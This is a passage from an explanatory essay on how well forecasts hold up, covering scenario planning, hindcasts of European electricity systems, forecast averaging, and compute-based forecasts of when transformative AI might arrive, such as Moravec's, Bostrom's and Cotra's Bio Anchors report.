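| Countless virtual communities | Coming soon | Right |
| Machines that mimic or surpass human learning | Needs a boost | Right |
| People living to their mid-80s in better health | On track | Wrong |
| Factory-built housing as the norm | On track | Wrong |
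| A global middle class that brings stability and some democracy | On track | Wrong |
| A global currency | On track | Wrong |
| Food engineered for each person's health | Needs a boost | Wrong |
| Universal health care in the United States | Needs a boost | Wrong |
| Effective international government | Needs a boost | Wrong |

Three of the four successes had arrived or nearly arrived by 2009. Hines had rated four of the seven failures "on track". A magazine's choice of highlights can't be used to calculate a success rate, and the verdict on lifespan is debatable, since the forecast on Hines's list was only that *more* people would reach their mid-80s. Still, the comparison suggests that "on track" ratings were a poor guide to what would happen, especially where a forecast depended on politics or on people changing their habits.

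The successes are all in computing, which matches the pattern in the audits of technology forecasts. Hines had noticed by 2009 that information technology was often arriving sooner than the team expected and genetics later. One of the book's few numerical forecasts was also close. It put world population in 2025 at about 8.4 billion, and the actual figure was about 8.2 billion.

### What scenarios do to judgement

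Considering scenarios led experts to inflate their probabilities in exercises that the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He was testing whether scenarios improve forecasts by making people think of outcomes they would otherwise miss. He asked specialists to consider possible futures for Canada and Japan, broke the broad outcomes into more specific ones, and asked how likely each was. Only one of the futures could happen, but the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The experts Tetlock classed as foxes, who normally forecast better than those he classed as hedgehogs, inflated their probabilities more because they could imagine more of the stories coming true.

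This also applies to multi-pathway forecasters, since they work from a list too. Suppose a technology has four independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. If thinking hard about each route raises the forecaster's estimate for it to 15%, her combined estimate rises to 48%. Listing many routes can therefore make a forecast too early, whereas single-pathway forecasts tend to be too late because they leave out rival routes. One safeguard is to estimate each route's chance of succeeding first, because those probabilities and the chance that none succeeds must total 100%.

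Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008), writing about projections of energy use and emissions, criticised the storylines that usually accompany emissions scenarios. They cited psychological evidence that adding detail to a story makes most people think it more likely and leaves them less able to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. But added detail can only make a story less likely, just as each extra step lowers a route's chance of success.

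Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found the first of these effects among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

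The second effect matters more for forecasting when a technology will arrive. A reader absorbed in a detailed account of how factories making blood from stem cells replaced donated blood may stop considering altered haemoglobin as an alternative, much as the forecaster who costed only one route did. The danger is greatest with a single long narrative, such as the AI 2027 scenario, and smaller when a team presents several narratives that reach the same result by different means.

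Tetlock's result, which concerns people who imagine too many futures, is compatible with Morgan and Keith's argument, which concerns people who imagine too few. A reader given three scenarios can assign too much probability to each of them and too little to all the futures that nobody wrote down.

### Scenarios as tests of decisions

Many scenario planners would accept most of this but say that it misses the purpose of their work. Cascio wants scenarios to be "usefully wrong". Hines argues that clients act on a forecast, or fail to, at about the time they receive it, so how it turns out matters less than whether it changed their thinking. A correct forecast might be filed away and never used.

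Advocates of scenarios most often cite the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, presented managers with scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* (1985) that Shell's managers had already thought about such a shock and so understood it sooner than their competitors.

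Shell's scenarios are poor evidence of forecasting skill, because the planners also described futures without the supply shock, and an evaluator who remembers only the future that happened ignores the others. The scenarios are better evidence about preparation, but that evidence is still limited. It covers one company and one crisis, the best-known account comes from the man who ran the exercise, and nobody can observe what Shell would have done without the scenarios. The record supports the claim that Shell had considered a supply shock before it came, but only weakly supports the larger claim that scenarios made the company more profitable than its rivals.

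Wack's account shows that a scenario set can fail by its planners' own standard, which is whether it helps managers make decisions. He wrote that his team's first attempts did not help and merely laid out obvious uncertainties.

The blood-substitute scenarios can make that standard more exact. Suppose a blood service is planning a new collection centre for the next 30 years. It can build one for $50 million or rent one for $60 million in total. In the first scenario, substitute plants open in the late 2030s, and the service can end the lease early after paying $25 million. In the other two, it needs the centre for the full 30 years. Building would cost $25 million more than renting in the first scenario, while renting would cost $10 million more than building in the others. A cautious manager would rent, and she might never have considered the question without the scenarios.

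The exercise would succeed if it changed the service's choice and if choices changed this way did better on average over many decisions. Someone should write down the original plan beforehand, to show whether the choice changed. One outcome proves little, because renting may have been the right choice even if no substitute ever arrives and it costs an extra $10 million. The best test would run the exercise in some of a company's divisions but not in similar ones. Hines's article counts how many forecasts are on track but doesn't report what any of the 18 sponsors did differently because of them.

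Judging scenarios by the decisions they inform still requires accurate probabilities. Renting is cheaper on average only if the chance of the first scenario is above 29%, where 25 times that chance equals 10 times the chance of the others. A manager who rents to limit her worst loss avoids stating a probability, but if she thinks the chance of the first scenario is 5%, she is paying a lot for insurance.

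The set must also include a scenario close to what actually happens. If the team had left out the scenario in which plants open in the 2030s, building would have looked best in every scenario, and a bad decision would have seemed safe. A power company that tested a new coal plant in 2010 against the IEA's three scenarios would have had the same problem, because solar remained a minor competitor in all of them.

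## What happens when one pathway and many are tested on the same history?

Audits compare forecasts that different people made about different subjects, so it is hard to tell how much the method mattered. A hindcast avoids this problem if one model produces both a single pathway and many alternatives from the same data. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) did this for the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014.

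### The cheapest pathway for British electricity

Many energy models calculate the cheapest way to meet demand. The modeller lists the kinds of power station available, what each costs to build and run, and how much electricity people will use. A computer finds the mix with the lowest total cost over several decades. Half of the 30 models that informed the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report worked this way, and most of those assumed perfect foresight, meaning that the calculation uses all future prices and demand from the start.

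Unlike the stem-cell plant, which is a single costed route, the cheapest pathway is a mix of technologies. But a forecaster who relies on it takes a similar risk, because she considers only one course of events.

Trutnevyte reconstructed what power stations and fuel had cost and how much electricity people had used. Running costs were hard to find, so she took those from later modelling studies. She then had the model find the cheapest pathway in five steps of five years. Finally, she used the same costs to price the power stations Britain actually built, and compared the two totals.

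The result depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a later cost counts than an earlier one. At 3.5% a year, a pound spent in 2014 counts as 44p in 1990, and at 8% it counts as 16p. The table shows how much more the real pathway cost than the cheapest one.

| Discount rate | Excess cost, 1990–2004 | Excess cost, 1990–2014 | Excess cost, 1990–2014, with varied inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
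| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Most of the excess built up after 2004, so it is smaller at the higher discount rate. The last column comes from 500 further runs at each rate, in which Trutnevyte drew technology costs, demand and some technical figures at random from plausible ranges. The excess over the full period never disappeared in these runs, so errors in her reconstructed data are unlikely to explain it.

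No pathway that meets the model's constraints can cost less than the cheapest one, so the real pathway's higher cost was expected and only the size of the gap is informative. The gap was 9% to 23% over 25 years, which is fairly small, and Trutnevyte concludes that costs were still one of the main forces behind what happened.

The cheapest pathway was a much worse guide to which power stations Britain would build. It included more new coal and nuclear plants and fewer gas plants than Britain built. In the early 1990s, just after the government privatised the industry, companies rushed to build gas-fired stations in what became known as the "dash for gas". The regional electricity companies wanted to weaken the dominant generators, so they signed contracts with new gas stations, some of which they partly owned. The regulator let them pass the cost on to customers, despite evidence that the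 new stations could be more expensive than those they replaced. Meanwhile, uncertain public support and the nuclear industry's debts held back new reactors.

The two pathways also diverged after 2005. Climate policy led companies to build wind farms and other renewables, which the cheapest pathway lacked because Trutnevyte had left climate policy out of the model. The model's inputs also already included the fall in demand after the 2008 financial crisis, so it stopped adding capacity, while real companies kept building.

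### Five hundred alternatives

People can build very different energy systems for nearly the same cost. Suppose solar power costs £50 per megawatt-hour and wind costs £51, and either could meet all demand. The cheapest pathway is then entirely solar. But a pathway with only wind costs just 2% more, so any mix of the two costs at most 2% extra.

Detailed models behave in much the same way. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) compared six studies of power systems in Europe and the western United States. When modellers allowed total costs to rise by 2%, wind capacity could change by up to 47% of the cheapest design's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68%. Reporting only the cheapest design therefore gives what they call "a false sense of certainty".

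The alternatives are near-optimal scenarios, modelled pathways that cost only slightly more than the cheapest one. Trutnevyte set a maximum cost and had the model generate 500 varied pathways that met demand within that limit. She repeated this for each of the 500 sets of random inputs, which gave 250,500 pathways for each discount rate, including the cheapest one for each set.

Across the near-optimal pathways, the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts, in a system of roughly 80 to 90 gigawatts. The real investment costs, total costs and greenhouse gas emissions all fell within the range of these pathways. The cheapest pathways missed the real costs, and even with varied inputs they matched the real emissions only some of the time.

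Part of the apparent advantage of many pathways over one was guaranteed. Trutnevyte set the cost limit at the largest excess she had found for the real pathway, 23% at the lower discount rate and 17% at the higher one, so the real pathway could not break it. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to choose the limit without knowing that excess. Earlier studies that Trutnevyte cites allowed an extra 10% to 30%. In her main run, a limit of 10% would have excluded the real pathway at either discount rate, while 20% would have included it.

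The result for emissions is less circular, because she didn't choose the limit to fit them. But it is still weak evidence, since a set this varied will enclose most outcomes.

Enclosing the real pathway is also much easier than matching it. Suppose the capacity of each of five technologies could fall anywhere in a 30-gigawatt range, and a guess counts as right if it is within 3 gigawatts. A random guess is right about one time in five for each technology, and about once in 3,125 tries for all five. With 500 random pathways, the chance that at least one matches is about 15%. If the same pathway must also match at a second date, the chance falls to about one in 20,000. Real capacities have to add up to meet demand, which improves these odds somewhat, but Trutnevyte agrees that a match would happen "only by sheer luck".

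Counting how often similar pathways appear among the 500 also doesn't show which pathway is most likely, because her method of generating alternatives favours extreme combinations. Many therefore cost exactly the maximum allowed.

Trutnevyte recommends using the set of pathways to find bounds, such as the least and most gas capacity Britain could have had at an acceptable cost. These bounds are soft, since they fail if people are willing to pay more than the limit. For someone deciding how many gas pipelines to build, they are still more useful than the cheapest pathway because they show how wrong a single plan could be.

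### Knowing the prices in advance

Having to guess future prices might have made a real forecast from 1990 less accurate than the hindcast on total costs, but not necessarily on the mix of power stations. The model built less gas partly because its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000. Investors in the early 1990s didn't know this rise was coming, and gas prices were falling at the time. A forecaster who also failed to foresee it might have predicted the dash for gas more accurately than the model did.

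The hindcast therefore tests whether Britain followed the pathway that was cheapest in hindsight, and Britain did not. Testing how well someone could have forecast the system in 1990 would require the prices that people expected at the time. Trutnevyte suggests using those prices as a next step, along with a version of the model that uses information about only the next few years.

### Thirty-one countries

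One country's history is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly as Britain was privatising its electricity industry at the time. Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte (2022), at the University of Geneva, later drew on 528 sources to assemble data for 31 European countries, published as *Historic data of the national electricity system transitions in Europe in 1990–2019*.

With so many countries and technologies, the choice of accuracy measure matters. If a model forecasts 20 gigawatts of wind and the real figure was 10, the ordinary percentage error is 100%. If it forecasts 10 and the real figure was 20, the error is only 50%, although both forecasts were out by a factor of two. A symmetric measure divides the error by the average of the two figures, which makes it 67% in both cases. But if a country has no solar power at all, the symmetric measure gives a forecast of one megawatt the same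 maximum error, 200%, as a forecast of ten gigawatts.

Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022), in *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, compared 24 accuracy measures and found that five worked best together. Three are symmetric percentage errors. One keeps the plus and minus signs, which shows whether a model is consistently too high or too low, and the other two ignore the signs and take the mean and median size of the error. The fourth uses logarithms, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for a large technology and a small one. The fifth is based on growth.

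The gap between the real and the cheapest pathway varied with how countries ran their electricity markets. Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions*, found that countries that opened their markets early had, on average, higher costs relative to their cheapest pathways, as well as lower emissions and more new renewables. Countries that opened their markets late but strongly supported renewables had the lowest relative costs. A cost limit that suits Britain may therefore be too loose or too tight elsewhere, and a forecaster would need to know how a country will govern its market before setting the limit.

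### Whether more detail helps

If the cheapest pathway fails because people care about more than cost, the obvious remedy is to add what they care about to the model. Fisch-Romito, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-country evidence on societal factors to include in energy transition modelling*, tried this in the same 31 countries. They used a simulation model, which imitates investment decisions instead of searching for the cheapest plan. They added six factors, separately and in combination:

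- Owners keep old plants running while they remain profitable.
- Owners retire plants early when a replacement would be cheaper.
- Investors respond less sharply to differences in cost.
- The cost of borrowing depends on the country and the technology.
- Public opposition can block a technology.
- Market rules and state ownership can favour or hinder renewables.

The best combination of factors reduced the error in installed capacity by up to 27%. The gain exceeded 15% in six countries, including Britain, mainly because the fuller model captured more of the growth in renewables after 2010. It was below 5% in 13 countries, and in Iceland and Latvia the plain model did best. Many combinations made the results worse, and only the results for the Netherlands improved with more than four factors. Fisch-Romito and colleagues conclude that a more complex model is not necessarily more accurate.

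Even this modest conclusion may overstate the value of the additions. Each of the six factors can be included or left out, which gives 2^6, or 64, versions of the model. Only one is the plain version, with none of the factors. If the factors shuffled the errors at random, the plain version would be the most accurate in only about one country in 64. Some countries lacked data and had as few as seven versions, which would raise its chance to about one in seven. Chance alone could therefore explain why another version did better than the plain one in 29 of 31 countries.

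The same is true of the factors that appeared most often in the best versions. Each factor is in half of the 64 versions, so picking a version at random for each of the 31 countries would include a given factor in about 15 of them, or somewhat fewer given the missing data. Public acceptance appeared in the best versions for 18 countries, borrowing costs for 15 and the survival of old plants for 14. The large gains in six countries are better evidence that some of the factors matter. A stronger test would choose the factors using the first 20 years and score them on the last ten.

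In 11 countries, the version that was most accurate for installed capacity was less accurate than the plain model for emissions or for the share of renewable electricity. A modeller who judges a pathway by one output can therefore choose a version that is less accurate for others.

### Turning past errors into ranges

Forecasters can also keep a single pathway and measure how wrong such pathways have been. In *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries*, Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2023) presented a way to do this with the cost-minimising model. In one example, they ran the model from a series of starting years up to 2009 and compared each run with what had happened by 2010. This gave them a set of errors for each forecast length from one to 20 years. They used the errors to put ranges around new projections, then checked the ranges against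 held-back data from 2011 to 2019.

They tried several ways of turning errors into ranges. One uses the past errors as they are, and another assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. A third relies on Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

chance of an error larger than k standard deviations ≤ 1/k².

For an 80% range, Chebyshev's inequality sets 1/k² to 0.2, so k, the number of standard deviations either side of the mean, is 2.24, compared with 1.28 for a bell curve. If the errors ten years ahead average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts, the bell curve gives a range of 2.6 gigawatts either side of the projection, and Chebyshev's inequality gives 4.5. The wider range is safer if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows.

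Wen and colleagues chose between the methods using a measure based on the interval score. In these preliminary results, no method was best for every output. For example, they used the Chebyshev method for solar capacity and unadjusted past errors for electricity from gas.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the alternatives. Past errors reflect everything the model left out, including new policies, rival technologies and delays, whether or not the modeller thought of them. A single pathway with a range based on those errors may therefore describe the uncertainty better than many scenarios that share an assumption.

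However, few past errors are available for judging long-range forecasts. In the example, 20 runs give an error for forecasts one year ahead, but only one run is long enough to give an error 20 years ahead. The runs also overlap, so an unexpected boom in solar power affects many of them at once, and their errors are far from independent. The team lists the shortage of long-range errors as a problem still to solve. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, there are no past errors, so a forecaster would have to use errors from other technologies.

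### When averaging forecasts helps

Forecasters who have several predictions of the same quantity can average them. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed 30 comparisons in *Combining Forecasts* (2001). Simple averaging produced errors that were, on average, 12.5% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* and found that simple averages are often as good as elaborate weighting schemes. One reason is that estimating the weights from limited data adds error.

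Averaging helps when the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. Suppose two forecasts of solar capacity are 40 and 60 gigawatts, and the outcome is 47. The forecasts miss by 7 and 13, or 10 on average, but their average of 50 misses by only 3. If the outcome is 100 instead, they miss by 60 and 40, or 50 on average, and their average also misses by 50. The IEA's solar scenarios were all too low, as in this second case.

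Forecasts that share most of their mistakes gain little from averaging, however many there are. If n unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average's error = (variance of one forecast's error) × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging five forecasts with uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is only 13%, which is close to Armstrong's average, and adding 45 more such forecasts would raise it only to 16%. If every forecast is also too low by the same amount, averaging does not remove that part of the error.

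This may be why adding one method whose errors have different causes helps a forecaster more than adding ten that use the same data. The expert surveys and models that Meng and colleagues compared mostly erred in the same direction, so averaging the two would not have corrected the bias.

### Why arrival dates are harder to test

None of these tests measures how well anyone can predict when a technology will first exist. Trutnevyte took the technologies in her model from studies published in the early 1990s, so the model only calculated how much of each to build. Averaged forecasts are usually of quantities such as sales or prices, which can be checked every month or year, whereas a technology has only one arrival date.

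To run a similar test on arrival dates, researchers would need a list of technologies people hoped for at some point in the past, including those that never arrived. They would then compare forecasts that followed one route with forecasts that combined all the routes known at the time. People today can't produce those forecasts fairly because they know which routes worked, so researchers would have to use old documents, or collect new forecasts and wait to see what happens.

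In the earlier example of two equal, independent routes, the technology has a 75% chance of arriving before the median date for one route alone, instead of 50%. Researchers would also need about two dozen unrelated technologies of this kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If all the routes also overran by 46%, the amount that offsets the effect of a second route, the single-route forecasts would look well calibrated. Researchers would therefore have to record rival routes and overruns separately to discover that the two errors had cancelled out.

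## How do compute-based AI forecasts turn the cost of computing into a date?

Forecasters can't run a hindcast on the arrival of human-level AI, but they have about a century of prices for computation. In a compute-based forecast, they estimate how much computation a machine would need to match human abilities, then use those prices to find the year in which someone could afford it. The stem-cell forecaster used the cost of her plant in much the same way.

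### Pricing a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. He couldn't count the brain's operations directly, so he looked for a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, and chose the retina. It detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take

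1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of that power when playing chess. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about one thirtieth efficiency on such an unnatural task.

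The date then depended on the price of the computer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1988 he forecast a $10,000 computer with the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he expected a $1,000 one in the 2020s. He set the price that low because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do, though he expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than fast enough. Choosing a cheaper computer therefore delayed his forecast date by more than a decade, with no change in his estimate of the brain's computing power.

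*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based its forecast on the fastest supercomputer instead of a cheap computer. Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For his higher estimate, about 10^17, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10^12. Getting to 10^14 would take about six doublings, and Bostrom allowed 12 to 18 months for each.

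| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | 10^14 | Best supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, higher figure | 10^17 | Best supercomputer | 2015–2024 |

These dates are for hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, within Bostrom's range, and no human-level AI followed. Bostrom had not said that it would, since he treated software as a separate problem. He offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for neuroscientists to learn enough about how the brain works, and added up to a decade for AI researchers to get machines as good as the best. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

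Both men had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a machine as fast as the brain is of little use until it has learned something. Moravec recognized this. He expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning, after which the makers would copy the results into every robot. But he didn't estimate how much computation the learning would take, so it didn't affect his forecast date.

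Leaving out the computation needed for training would have been a large omission even for a machine that learned as quickly as a child. A computer doing 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 operations in total. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, need far more training than a child does.

### Pricing the training

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as the Bio Anchors report, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The estimate is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and assumes training would use the algorithms available in 2020.

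Cotra also started from the brain. Joe Carlsmith had written a report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where they both worked. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was ten times higher than 10^15, at 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the model's equivalent of a second of human thought. The extra factor of ten allows for designs in 2020 being cruder than the brain. Her estimate for running a mind was only about a hundred times Moravec's, made more than two decades earlier. Nearly all the computing that her forecast added to his was for training.

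For most of her estimates she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. K × P^α is the number of tries the model needs, which grows with P, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. Cotra took K and α from evidence on how existing networks learn.

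She estimated P from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. These networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she thought a model would need to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with a person, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model using 10^16 FLOP a second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

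Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, or how long one try lasts, and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. For a model that answers customer service calls, the horizon is at most the few minutes a call lasts, and probably far less, since much of the work is learning to write sensible English. But a transformative effect might require abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, and then one try could last years. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, explains in a summary of the report why the horizon isn't obvious from the task. A model that has practised writing the next sentence of an essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*).

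The median requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the lower figure is enough for 10^15 seconds of practice, or about 30 million years, and the higher one for about 300 trillion years. Developers could fit this practice into less time by running many copies at high speed, but they would still have to pay for every operation.

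### The six anchors

Cotra split the neural network estimate into three by horizon, and added three estimates that come more directly from biology.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a child grows up, about 10^24 FLOP by the calculation above. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had already taken about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's median was much higher, about 10^28, which allows for machines that learn less efficiently than children. The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, under a billion, but that each try during training takes a very long time. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, roughly 10^25 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*,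 a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, this calculation correctly treats the contribution of every animal other than nematode worms as negligible.

The table lists the anchors from least to most computing required. The medians for the lifetime and neural network anchors come from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor is the right one, and the last column gives the running total.

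| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the six anchors is right. Each anchor is a wide distribution rather than a single number, so the last column is not the chance that a training run of that size is enough. Cotra also lowered the probability of the smallest compute requirements, because developers had already trained models of nearly that size without transformative effects. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

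### What developers can afford

Karnofsky estimates that such a training run would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. Three projected trends make it affordable. In Cotra's best guess, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the computation needed.

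To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained successive image-recognition programs until each matched AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 30% a year according to Astral Codex Ten. This was partly because researchers could aim directly at an image-recognition benchmark, whereas nobody had a transformative model to improve, and partly because such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecast.

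The date comes from comparing the two halves of the report. For any year Y,

P(affordable by Y) = P(required FLOP ≤ largest run anyone can afford in Y).

Cotra's best guess was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky summarizes the same result as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

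This spread of dates comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how much computing is required. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for core variables, such as the halving time of prices, when she should have used distributions (quoted by Astral Codex Ten). Including uncertainty about those variables would have widened the range of dates.

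### The gap formula

Anyone can approximate the calculation in one line. Effective compute is the computation in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, here 2020. If it grows at a constant rate,

years = log(required FLOP / largest run today) / log(yearly growth of effective compute).

Astral Codex Ten describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude, which would take the largest run from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, and says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year. The logarithm of 3.6 to base 10 is 0.556, so

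years = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6.

Counting from 2020, this gives about 2042.

In this formula, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only 1.8 years. Doubling the growth rate to 7.2 cuts the wait to 14 years, the same effect as lowering the requirement by a factor of more than 10,000. The date therefore depends less than one might expect on the strange-looking biology and more on the trends, on which Cotra spent less time.

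But 2042 is ten years earlier than her median. Constant growth leaves out the limit on spending. The cost of a training run can rise from a few million dollars to a billion in five years, because a large company can easily afford a billion. At that rate, though, the cost would soon exceed the size of the whole economy. A rough reconstruction with three periods comes much closer to her median. It assumes that the largest run of 2020 cost $5 million, that algorithms improve by 30% a year throughout, and that spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042.

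| Period | Spending on the largest run | Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | Rises from $5 million to $1 billion | 4.9× a year | 3.5 |
| 2025–2042 | Doubles every two years | 2.4× a year | 6.5 |
| 2042–2050 | Grows with the economy, at 3% a year | 1.8× a year | 2.0 |

The gap now closes in 2050. In this reconstruction, growth averages about 3.5-fold a year over the 2020s, so the figure of 3.6 is about right for that decade but too high for later ones.

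The assumption of constant growth also leaves out physical limits. If effective compute kept growing by 1.8 times a year from 2050 to 2100, it would gain another twelve orders of magnitude and easily reach even the evolution anchor, which would put the probability near 90%. Cotra's "almost 80%" is lower because she assumed that the gains from cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually level off. The formula also omits delays outside computing. Karnofsky notes that developers must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model enormous numbers of tries at hard tasks, any of which could delay the project after the computation becomes affordable.

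### Six prices for one route

Bio Anchors uses six anchors and gives a probability for each date. But five of the anchors, and arguably the sixth, are rival estimates of the computation needed for one very large training run, so Bio Anchors isn't a multi-pathway forecast in the full sense. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Cotra described her proxy for the arrival of transformative AI as the computation needed to train a single model.

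If the six anchors in Bio Anchors had been separate routes that all worked, the one requiring the least compute would have set the date. That is the lifetime anchor, which is five orders of magnitude above GPT-3. At 3.6 times a year, that gap closes in nine years, so the forecast would have been 2029. Cotra instead gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and averaged it with the rest. She was right to, because the anchors are conflicting estimates of the compute needed for the same training run. At most one can be correct, and forecasters handle that kind of uncertainty by averaging. A seventh anchor could therefore move the median date in either direction, while a second real route could only make it earlier.

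The evolution anchor comes closest to being a separate route, because a developer could in principle search for intelligence by simulating natural selection. It also requires the most computation of the six anchors, so it adds almost nothing to the chance of an early arrival.

Karnofsky lists routes that the report leaves out. Programmers might write some of the key abilities directly, which would take far less computation than training a system to acquire them. Researchers might train a system how to learn, so that it needs less practice on everything else. Or companies might build many specialised systems for their own purposes and eventually connect them to automate science, without anyone paying for one enormous training run. This last route resembles the Manhattan Project's chain of uranium plants, where engineers combined methods that had started as competitors.

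Leaving them out doesn't tell us whether the forecast is too early or too late, because the training run may also fail or need steps whose cost nobody has estimated. Karnofsky suspected that the report's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, though his own best guesses were close to its dates. Readers later disagreed about whether 2052 was a median.

### AI that speeds up AI research

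Karnofsky suspects that the Bio Anchors date is too late, partly because AI that falls short of being transformative might still earn a lot of money or help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient. Either would bring the large training run forward, even without a second route. In Bio Anchors, the trends in chips and algorithms don't depend on how capable AI has become.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built this feedback into a model published in 2023. As effective compute rises in the model, AI systems take over a growing share of the economy's tasks, including tasks in chip and algorithm research. This speeds up the research, which makes the next systems more capable, so they take over more tasks. The model also allows for research getting harder as people use up the easy improvements, so doubling research effort does not double the rate of progress indefinitely.

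Bostrom had described a similar loop in 1998, but he expected it to begin once machines reached human level, so it affected only what happened afterwards. In Davidson's model the loop begins earlier and so changes the arrival date. According to Astral Codex Ten, it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

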